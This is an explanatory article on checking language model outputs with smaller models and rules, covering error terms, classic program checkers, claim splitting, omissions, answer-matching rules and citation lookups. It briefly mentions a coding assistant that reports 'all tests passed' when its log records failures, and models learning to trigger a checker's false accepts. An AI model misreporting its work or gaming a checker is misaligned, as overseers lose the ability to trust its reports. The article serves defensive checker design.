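# Checking a large language model's outputs with a smaller model or with rules

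## What a companion checker is and where the idea comes from

A companion checker is a component that checks a large language model's outputs and is much simpler than the model itself. It passes or flags each output, and a person or another program acts on the result. Users usually cannot see why a large model gave a particular answer, but they can often compare the answer with something they trust.

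An insurer might use a large model to answer customers' questions about their policies. A customer asks about a burst pipe, and the model drafts a reply saying that the policy covers water damage up to £5,000, the customer pays the first £250, and the claim must arrive within 30 days. Before the reply goes out, it is checked by a short program and a small model, neither of which could have written it. The program extracts the three numbers and compares them with the customer's record. The small model, which has no other task, reports whether the policy document supports the remaining sentences. If the record gives a 28-day deadline, the program flags the draft and a member of staff corrects it.

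Engineers also attach simpler companions to large models for other purposes, and the purposes are easy to mix up. A companion can replace the large model on some inputs. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020), for example, a user can take a readable rule's slightly less accurate prediction in place of the opaque model's. A companion can also explain the large model by describing what in the input moved it towards its answer. From here on, "companion checker" means a companion that only tests whether the large model's output is right. When the insurer's program passes the figure of £250, staff learn that the reply agrees with the record, but not how the model arrived at the figure, which may have been a lucky guess.

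### Terms

The *generator* is the large model whose outputs are being checked. The *checker* is whatever passes or flags those outputs; many papers call it a "verifier". A *rule-based check* is a fixed program, such as a comparison, a lookup, a test or a proof checker. A *small checking model* is a trained model, usually far smaller than the generator, used only to diagnose faults. Most checkers compare the output with a *reference*. For the insurer, the reference is the customer's record and the policy document; elsewhere it might be an answer key, a test suite or a written rule. Since a reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, many checkers work on single *claims*, which are statements that can each be judged right or wrong separately.

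The terms for errors are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the generator drafts 1,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker sorts them like this:

| | Checker passes | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 20 (false accepts) | 80 |
| Right replies | 855 | 45 (false rejects) |

The *base error rate*, the share of replies that are wrong before any check, is 10%. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong replies that the checker flags, is 80%. A *false accept* is a wrong reply that the checker passes, and a *false reject* is a correct reply that it flags. Out of 1,000 replies, the checker passes 875, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among passed replies is about 2.3%. Staff have to read the other 125, 45 of which are correct.

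Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a checker that passed everything would be right 90% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore credits a checker only for how much it improves on always giving the likelier verdict. A common alternative is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong outputs flagged and the share of right outputs passed. In the example, the checker's balanced accuracy is the average of 80% and 95%, or 87.5%. A checker that passes everything gets 50%.

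The terms "false accept" and "false reject" are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", which papers use in opposite senses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, treat a correct solution as the positive case, so their false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejected. In most fault detection, a positive result is a flag, so the same mistake is a false positive. Anyone comparing published error rates has to find out which convention each paper follows.

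Some failures do not show up in a table like the one above. A *shared error* is a mistake that the generator makes and the checker misses, perhaps because both learned it from the same text. An *exploitable error* is a false accept that a model can learn to trigger, on purpose or through training. A checker has *rule blindness* when it fails to change its verdict after someone changes or removes the rule it is supposed to apply.

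### Why a simpler component can judge a more complex one

A much smaller checker can catch a mistake the generator made, such as the wrong number of days, partly because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number. Finding its prime factors is hard, but multiplying proposed factors to see whether they give the number is trivial. Children learn to check subtraction in a similar way, by adding the answer to the number they subtracted and seeing whether they get the original number.

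An output can be easier to check when its producer supplies extra information with it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses sorting as an example. To check a sorted list, a checker must confirm that the numbers never decrease, which takes a single pass, and that they are the same numbers as in the input, which is essentially as much work as sorting them again. But if the sorting program also reports where in the input each number came from, the checker can confirm the second condition in a single pass too. Similarly, a language model's output is easier to check if it quotes the passage behind each statement.

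For language models, how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the kind of task. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational tasks, such as factoring; aesthetic tasks, where a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it; and factual recall. To study factual recall, they ran a controlled experiment in which they trained eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, so for part of training they were decent checkers but very poor generators. The researchers then retrained the models on changed answers. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but tended to accept both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A checking model that works from memory can therefore accept an outdated claim, which is one reason to give it a reference.

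A small checker is also easier to trust. A competent person can read a fifty-line program in an afternoon, test it, and run it on every output with very little computation. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) bases an approach to software on this idea, in which each program should deliver, along with its output, a "witness" that a simple checker can inspect. Suppose a program reports that nobody can colour the points of a network red and green so that every link joins two different colours. Its witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Anyone who tries to alternate colours around the loop will see that the claim is true, without knowing how the program found the loop. McConnell and colleagues add that the user should also find it easy to understand why the witness proves the answer, a condition that builders of checkers tend to forget.

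A checker this small can also be formally proved correct. The paper with the sorting example does this for its fourteen-line checker, using a proof assistant. For comparison, it cites a proof of a 1,000-line compiler optimisation that took a 10,000-line script and more than a year of an expert's time.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In the late 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a matrix product without multiplying the matrices. His test is a clear example of a check that takes much less computation than the work it checks. A program takes two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a third, C, as their product. The schoolbook method of computing AB takes about n³ steps. Faster methods exist, but their code is more complex and so may have more bugs, which UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives as the reason for the check.

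The checker draws a random list x of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by x. Each of these three multiplications of a table by a list takes about n² steps (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). If A(Bx) and Cx differ anywhere, the checker rejects C. If they agree, it repeats the test with a new random x, and it accepts C after k agreements.

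Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If x = (0, 1), the checker finds that A(Bx) is (22, 50) but Cx is (22, 51), so it rejects C. If x = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s expose the error.

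A wrong product passes a trial with probability at most 1/2. Etessami gives the proof in *Randomized Algorithms*. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dx is then s + d·xⱼ, where s is the sum of the other terms in the row. Suppose xⱼ is drawn last, after s is fixed. The entry is s if xⱼ is 0 and s + d if xⱼ is 1. At most one of these values is zero, which gives the bound of 1/2. The trials are independent, so a wrong product passes all k of them with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for k = 20. A correct product always passes, because ABx = Cx for every x.

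For tables with 1,000 rows, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for schoolbook multiplication. The randomness in the bound comes entirely from the checker's own random choices, so the bound holds for every wrong C, including one designed to pass the check, provided the designer could not see x in advance.

### Blum and Kannan's theory of program checking

Manuel Blum turned such tricks into a general theory in the late 1980s, and the standard reference is Blum and Kannan (1995), *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition. The checker receives an input and may run the program under test as often as it needs. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must answer "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses k. If the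 program's output on this particular input is wrong, the checker must answer "buggy" with at least that probability. (For a program that is right on this input and wrong on some other, either verdict will do.)

The definition so far would allow a useless checker that runs a second program, known to be correct, and compares the results. To exclude it, the theory requires the checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. This saves time, and Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) point out in *Spot-Checkers* that a checker this fast must also be a different algorithm from any that solves the task. That is useful because rerunning the same code would only repeat its bugs.

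Kompella and Adleman's own checker tests a program largely by running it on related inputs. The program computes aᵇ modulo m, the central operation in RSA encryption. Since aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ, the checker can pick a random f, run the program to get all three powers, and check that the first two multiply to give the third. A program could pass this test with answers that are consistent but all wrong, so the checker first establishes that the program is right for most exponents, working up from small ones that it can compute directly. People who check a language model by asking it the same question several ways usually skip that step.

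### What is lost with free text and trained checkers

All of these results need an exact statement of what a correct output is, such as "C equals AB". "An accurate reply about a burst pipe" is not exact enough. The insurer's program keeps part of the old guarantee, because it always compares 30 with 28 correctly. But it can make a mistake in finding the number if the draft uses wording such as "you have a month to tell us", and it checks nothing else in the reply.

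A trained checker offers much weaker guarantees. Freivalds' bound holds for every wrong product, whereas a catch rate of 80% is an average over some test set and may hide a kind of mistake that the checker almost never catches. Ergün and colleagues rejected even a stronger guarantee, that the checker catches every wrong output with some probability, because a very wrong output could still pass most of the time. A trained checker will also flag some right answers. Repeating the check no longer drives the error towards zero, because a model that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it the same way again. A checker's speed doesn't guarantee that it uses a different method from the generator, since a small model may run a hundred times faster and still have learned the same falsehoods.

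Researchers built trained checkers anyway, because they had nothing better for most text. An early line of work was on *textual entailment*, the task of deciding whether someone who read a given passage would conclude that a given sentence is true. Shared competitions on it began in 2005. Researchers later used classifiers built for this task to test whether machine-written summaries were faithful to their sources, and the insurer's small model makes the same kind of check against a policy document.

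OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) set the pattern for checking reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. Later papers, including *V-STaR* (2024), call such a checker an outcome-supervised reward model. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

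The verifier could be much smaller than the generator and still help a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse cues rather than careful checking. Its training labels were also flawed, because they counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even through bad reasoning. When their smaller verifier chose among more candidates, results improved up to about 400 candidates and then got worse. The generator had not been trained to fool the verifier, but they explained that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that happen to do so, and picking the top score selects them.

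## Deciding what to check and what to check it against

A program or a small model can't settle whether a reply is "good". The insurer's checks work because someone replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the draft gives the same number of days as the customer's record. Each of these compares one claim with one reference, so anyone building a checker has to decide how to split an output into claims, and then what to compare each claim with.

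### Splitting an output into claims

If the generator fills in a form, the fields are already separate claims. Free text needs a splitter, which is usually another language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one called Claimify, which works through an answer sentence by sentence. It first discards anything nobody could verify, such as "iconic" in a sentence about the iconic American flag and its 50 stars. It then looks for ambiguity. For example, "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who, which policy or which year. If the surrounding text doesn't settle this, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. A person should then check that sentence, because otherwise it reaches the user unchecked. Claimify divides the remaining text into single claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, putting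 inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The rewriting matters because the checker sees each claim on its own, and a claim can look complete when it isn't. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith supported government regulation. A splitter might reduce it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that he opposes regulating health care, and the checker would reject a sentence that was right. Missing context can also lead the checker to accept a claim on the wrong evidence. A sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies might become "Miller has been described as an architect", which the checker could accept because of evidence about a John Miller who designs buildings.

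To measure this, they checked claims twice, once as extracted and once with the missing context restored, and searched for evidence separately each time. The verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some of those changes may be noise from the searches, but that is a lot of error to add before checking begins.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases that a checker judged correctly as a whole but wrongly after they were split into separate claims. They found lost context (including links such as "because"), vague wording, needless fragments and changed meanings. One splitter, given an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter, produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't specify what "its" refers to or what the factor affected. Another splitter produced clearer claims but omitted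 the answer's last sentence.

Dropped claims are more worrying, because nobody checks them and the reply can pass even if they are false. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four tools for splitting text into claims on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and 89% to 99% of the extracted claims followed from the text. But VeriScore, one of the two tools that did best on that measure, covered only 56% of the verifiable information, compared with 88% for Claimify.

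More recent splitters rarely misstate simple text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original and 13 that made no sense alone. Splitters still make errors on harder text. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) tested three splitters on long answers about subjects such as virology and business. Two large models, used as judges, found that between 1% and 9% of claims did not follow from the answer and 2% to 9% did not stand alone.

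A splitter can also correct errors that it should expose, so *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its splitter copy claims word for word. This conflicts with rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise because they show which words the splitter added.

### How finely to split

Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the sentence is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it may fail when checked against a figure that includes those departments. If it is checked as a single claim, the whole sentence fails even when only the year is wrong. Their method keeps the core statement together with its qualifiers and asks the checker to mark which part is wrong.

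Splitting an output into smaller claims doesn't always help. On sentences from Wikipedia, Hu and colleagues found that cutting claims into the smallest possible facts raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 55% to 57%, but lowered a stronger one's from 80% to 71%. Liu and colleagues got their best results on short claims without splitting them. Splitting is more useful for long outputs, where a checker can miss a single wrong detail among correct ones. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells the checker described in *GauntletScore*, tested it on summaries of news articles. It caught 33 of 57 faulty summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Much of the gain came from reading one sentence at a time, which also made the checker strict enough to reject fair paraphrases elsewhere.

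Another drawback of very fine splitting is the number of checks it requires. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. For most purposes, splitting a long reply into sentences, without splitting the short sentences further, seems like the sensible default.

No splitter preserves everything, because some errors are in how the claims relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and reordered the true events in them to suggest false causes. In one, a man's violence comes after his partner's outing with someone else, when it actually came before. A model that checked the smallest facts separately scored 50% at telling true summaries from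 misleading ones, the same as guessing. The same model scored 64% when given the whole text.

### What a pass establishes

When the reference is a source document, a pass shows that the document supports the claim, not that the claim is true. *MiniCheck* describes a summary of a broadcast about airlines, which says experts disagree that weather and labour problems are beyond the airlines' control. In the transcript, the expert accepts that weather is beyond their control and disputes only labour, so the summary's claim about weather fails. The check doesn't test whether the expert is right about labour. A document can be mistaken or out of date, and a true claim will fail if the document doesn't cover it.

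An answer key allows a stricter comparison, but a match shows only that the output agrees with whoever wrote the key. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as keys for judging AI-written notes. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Having a model review the key is only a partial remedy. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries researchers had planted in keys, but only 10% and 15% of the missing entries. A key reviewed this way will still lack some valid answers, so the check will wrongly reject outputs that give them.

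Looking something up in a registry or database can establish that it exists and that its recorded details match, which is very useful in law. Hobbs and Hinson cite a case in which eight of the nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious, and a lookup would have exposed all eight. They also describe an AI-drafted message that credited an attorney with an appeal court ruling, although he had only written about the case, not argued it. Looking up the ruling alone would have missed this error, because the ruling was real.

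Executable tests show whether code gives the expected results on the inputs someone tried. The log of a test run is also a useful reference. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when the log records two failures.

If the rule is formal, a logic solver or proof checker can prove that the output satisfies it in every case the rule covers. This is the strongest guarantee a check can give, but it applies only to the rule as written. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the theorem isn't the one that was meant to be proved.

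A checker with no reference can establish only that it found no conflict with what it learned in training, but this is still useful. When Fox and colleagues gave a model clinical texts without any source, it caught 51% of the faulty ones and flagged 10% of the correct ones. However, Davidson and colleagues' experiment showed that a model relying on its training may accept a claim that is no longer true.

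### An invented example: travel expenses

In this invented example, an employee is going to a five-day conference abroad and asks the company's assistant how much to claim for meals and whether the trip needs approval. The assistant must fill in five fields. It cites clause 4.2 of the staff handbook, gives a rate of 60 euros a day, computes a total of 300 euros, and enters "not needed" under approval. Its stated reason is that clause 4.2 waives approval for trips of up to five days.

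The clause, rate, total and reason are correct. The approval entry is wrong because clause 4.3 makes an exception for trips booked less than a week before departure, which a manager must approve. The employee booked yesterday and leaves in three days, and the reply doesn't mention the exception.

| Part of the reply | Question | Who or what checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields | Is each one present and of the right type? | Format rule | Pass |
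| Clause 4.2 | Does the handbook have this clause? | Lookup in the list of clauses | Pass |
| 60 euros a day | Does the finance department's table give this rate? | Lookup in the table | Pass |
| 300 euros | Is 60 × 5 equal to 300? | Recomputation | Pass |
| The stated reason | Does clause 4.2 support it? | Small checking model | Pass |
| Approval not needed | Does this follow from clause 4.2 for a five-day trip? | Person | Pass |

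The reply passes all six checks, but the employee's claim may still be rejected. Even the person passes the reply, because they are asked about clause 4.2. Giving the small model clause 4.3 as well might lead it to flag "not needed" as too broad. But someone has to know that clause 4.3 is relevant, and a search for text resembling the claim may return only clause 4.2. If the reply had given only the reason and no conclusion, it would have contained no false statement to flag.

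To catch the omission, the company has to start from the handbook. It could list every condition on approval in section 4, then look for each one in the reply. It would then find that the reply leaves out the late-booking exception.

### How common omissions are

Most of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where they are common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suspected omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the summaries. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested advice on treating strokes, models working alone had an omission rate of 38.5% and an invented-content rate of 33.6%. The problem also occurs outside medicine.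 In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed answers to questions about scholarly papers, and all ten raised incompleteness without being asked about it.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no passage to inspect. Fox and colleagues measured the effect by giving models pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error. Across eight ways of asking, the models ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to look for missing information mostly made them flag more notes, sound and flawed alike.

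Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 25% of them while flagging 3% of complete notes, and another caught 37% while flagging 6%. Someone also has to decide which facts belong on the list, and the choice isn't obvious. Two leading models grading the importance of the same details agreed little more than chance would predict, until the researchers gave their graders a written rubric.

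The table below uses the travel reply to show which checks can detect each type of error. "Can see it" means the check has the information it needs, though it may still miss the error. A person with enough time and the right documents could find any of these errors, so the table lists a person only for errors that no other check can detect.

| Error | Example | Can see it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
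| Format | The approval field is empty | Format rule | Checks on the other fields |
| Nonexistent reference | The reply cites clause 4.9 | Lookup in the list of clauses | Format rule, since "4.9" looks like a clause number |
| Contradiction of the source | The reply gives the limit as ten days | Small checking model with clause 4.2 | Lookup that only confirms the clause exists |
| Unsupported addition | The reply adds that receipts are unnecessary, which the handbook doesn't mention | Small checking model with the whole handbook | Rules written for the expected fields |
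| Arithmetic | The total is 350 euros | Recomputation | Lookup of the daily rate |
| Omission | The reply leaves out clause 4.3 | List of required points, with a search for each in the reply | Every check that starts from the reply's own claims |
| Outdated source | The rate rose last month, but the checker has the old table | Lookup in a register of current versions | Any comparison with the old table |
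| Wrong reasoning, right answer | The reply reaches 300 euros from six days at 50 euros | Separate check of each step | Answer key that contains only the total |
| Misstated requirement | The company meant to waive approval for three days but wrote five | Person who knows what the company intended | Every check against the rule as written, including a formal proof |

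## Writing rules that compare answers and look up references

Whoever writes a rule-based check has to decide in advance which differences between the output and the reference matter. For example, the program needs one instruction to treat "300.00 EUR" and "300 euros" as the same amount, and another for "three hundred euros". Many of the errors these rules make come from differences that nobody thought of.

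### Comparing an answer with a key

Most of the evidence about rules that compare answers comes from mathematics, where developers train and test models on large sets of problems with answer keys. One widely used checker is Hugging Face's Math-Verify. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a common form, and compares it with the key.

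Extracting an answer is easiest when the generator marks it. The documentation of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, describes a parser that reads the model's answer from between two tags. Without a mark, a rule may extract the wrong text. If a response ends, "Two of the four tanks are full, so the fraction is 1/2," a rule that takes the last number gets 2 instead of 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on one standard mathematics test by up to 10 points.

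The next step, normalisation, removes trivial differences such as extra spaces, a final full stop or the comma in 10,000. Some rules also delete units, which can remove a difference that matters, because "3 hours" and "3 minutes" both become "3". Programmers write the lists of units by hand. The list in an answer parser from inclusionAI includes "mph", "sq m" and "monkey", the last presumably from an exercise about animals.

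The program can then compare the two answers by string, by number or by algebra. A string comparison checks whether they match character for character. A numeric comparison converts both to numbers and allows a small difference for rounding. With a relative tolerance t, it accepts an answer a for a key r if |a − r| ≤ t·|r|. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. The table below shows the results of all three comparisons for five pairs of answers, assuming a tolerance of 0.01% and a numeric comparison that ignores units.

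| Key | Output | String | Numeric | Symbolic | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 3 hours | 3 minutes | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| (a + 5)(b + 2) | ab + 2a + 5b + 10 | Reject | No verdict | Accept | Accept |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

None of the comparisons accepts "180 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours". The numeric comparison compares 3 with 180, and the algebra software treats "hours" and "minutes" as unrelated unknowns. Converting every duration to minutes during normalisation fixes this, but only if whoever writes the rules anticipates durations.

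Angles are harder to compare. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the key was π/4, the model answered 45°, and a rule rejected the answer even though the two are the same angle. π/4 is also an ordinary number, about 0.785, and only the question, which these rules don't use, shows that it stands for an angle here.

### How often the rules reject right answers

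Huang and colleagues measured such errors on 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collecting two responses to each problem from a mix of models, 8,000 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each response agreed with the answer key, and two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 nearly always gave the same labels. The researchers then ran three common rule checkers on the responses from one of the stronger models.

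Answers that passed were right about 99% of the time or more. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, rejected 14% of right answers on average, and the paper uses this as its headline figure for rules. The other two checkers, which can interpret LaTeX, the notation that models generally use for formulas, rejected 7% to 8%. On a separate set of questions from subjects such as physics and finance, all three rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers.

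The rules also rejected more right answers as the generator got stronger. The Hugging Face checker rejected about 8% of right answers from two reasoning models, and a smaller share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hardest problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. One such problem asks how many crossing points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon have. The key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, while the model wrote out the equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Because a rule's error rate can change when the generator is upgraded, it should be measured again after each upgrade.

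In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They had a model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a properly marked answer but failed a popular rule checker. Two other models judged these again, and both accepted 38.5% of them, which the researchers counted as right. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality.

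The paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, which would make the rule look far worse than it is. Even when a rule has a modest error rate, a large share of its rejections can be false alarms. Suppose a rule rejects every wrong answer and 8% of right ones. If the generator gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, the rule rejects 448 answers, of which 48, or 11%, are right. If a better generator gets 900 right, the rule rejects 172 answers, of which 72, or 42%, are right. Staff who review the rejected answers will mistake the generator's improvement for a decline in the rule.

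### Testing the rule itself

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers on rewritten answer keys instead of model outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 keys in ways that keep their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection of a rewrite is an error by the checker, so nobody needs to judge the case.

Four configurations of common checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites that each was supposed to handle. The two lowest figures came from Math-Verify under different settings, which led to opposite verdicts on half of the pairs. A model's published score on a mathematics test therefore depends partly on the checker's settings. Xin notes that papers almost never report these settings.

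Most of the failures were trivial. In Math-Verify's default configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of them. For example, it accepted 1/2 in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A few lines of code could remove most of these errors, although earlier reports had blamed the difficulty of interpreting LaTeX. String comparison with thorough normalisation scored best overall, but it still rejected a quarter of the rewrites that swapped fractions and decimals, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

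The configuration that scored 87.3% never rejected a right answer. It failed to interpret the other 12.7% of rewrites and gave no verdict on them. A rule should report this as a separate result, "could not check". Unchecked output reaches the user if the system treats this result as a pass, while a flag will make staff assume that something is wrong with the answer, and they won't know that the rule needs repair.

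This configuration also accepted some wrong answers because it used a relative tolerance of 0.01%, which allows a difference of 1 for a key of 10,000. When Xin changed whole-number keys by one, the configuration accepted none of the changed answers below 10,000 and all from 10,000 up. With this rule, the insurer would accept £12,001 for £12,000, which hardly matters, but also policy number 48213 for 48212. Tolerances are useful for measurements and rounded amounts, but identifiers, dates and counts need an exact match.

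Xin's method is easy to copy on a small scale. A developer can take a hundred real answer keys, rewrite each in the ways the generator tends to phrase answers, make some small changes that alter the meaning, and look at every wrong verdict.

### Format checks

A format check, such as the one on the travel reply's five fields, usually runs first because other rules need a value to work on.

Format checks can accept wrong answers and flag right ones. A pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits accepts 2026-02-30, a date that doesn't exist. A calendar check would reject that date but still accept any real date, even if it's the wrong answer. A strict format check will flag right answers that lack the expected mark. Xu and colleagues left unmarked responses out of their count, so their 38.5% doesn't include right answers lost this way.

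The format that one rule requires can also cause errors in the next rule. Developers often tell a model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box so that it is easy to extract. When Xin gave the configurations correct answers still in the box, one accepted none and another accepted 75%. Xin doesn't count this as a defect, since some of these checkers are designed to run after another program removes the box. But a team that joins two such programs without testing them together could reject every correct answer.

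### Looking up citations and packages

If an output names a court case, a paper or a software package, a program can look it up. This is worth doing for court filings, which sometimes contain material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely attributes to better models and tools. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, with some exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and doesn't attempt to count every fake citation.

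A lookup needs to cover every citation, because a lawyer can be sanctioned over a filing that is mostly accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the LeTennier case, in which the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material.

Looking up a reference takes much the same steps as comparing answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites "United States v. Farris, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026)". A program would split this into the parties, the volume (171), the series of law reports (F.4th), the page (920), the court and the year. It would find the case that starts on that page of that volume, then compare the parties, court and year with the citation. This comparison is needed because an invented citation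 can point to a page where a real case starts.

Fake references to academic papers also tend to contain real parts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which didn't exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written, so searching only for the author's name wouldn't have caught them. Reference lookups can also be done on a large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

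A lookup can also reject a real reference. The database may not yet include a recent decision, or the citation may abbreviate a journal's name in an unusual way. A "not found" result proves an error only when the register is complete, as a company's list of its own handbook clauses should be. With any other register, the result is a reason for a person to check the reference.

A rule can easily check whether a software package exists in a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python, but anyone can register an unused name there. If a generator often invents the same package name, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name, and the lookup will then accept the package. A safer rule would compare the name with a list of packages that the company has approved.

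### What a lookup cannot show

A false statement can cite a real case, as in the message that credited an attorney with someone else's appeal. This happens often enough in court filings that Charlotin records "fabricated" and "misrepresented" cases separately. The entry for Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a Mississippi case from December 2025, lists three misrepresented cases and one fabricated case, the only one of the four that a lookup could have caught.

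Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they retrieve real sources before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study of such tools that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Some courts now require both kinds of check. One recent court rule, which UNC Law Library quotes, requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Hobbs and Hinson mention a rule that the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026. It would require a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

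Once it has the text of the decision, a program can do part of this by searching for the quoted words. It has to normalise both texts first, since a filing may use different quotation marks or replace part of a sentence with dots. False quotations are among the more frequent problems reported in Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), though they are less common than fabricated citations.

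A writer can satisfy a quotation check without fixing the underlying error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The corrected filing would pass a case lookup, and a quotation check would have no quotations to test. To find the error, a person or a small checking model has to read the decisions and compare them with the filing's account.

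### Which way a rule errs

Gupta and Joshi find that rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. A right answer can take many forms, and the programmer foresees only some of them, whereas a wrong answer rarely matches the key. However, a rule that tests a stand-in for the real requirement tends to err by accepting wrong answers, because an output can have the tested property and still be wrong.

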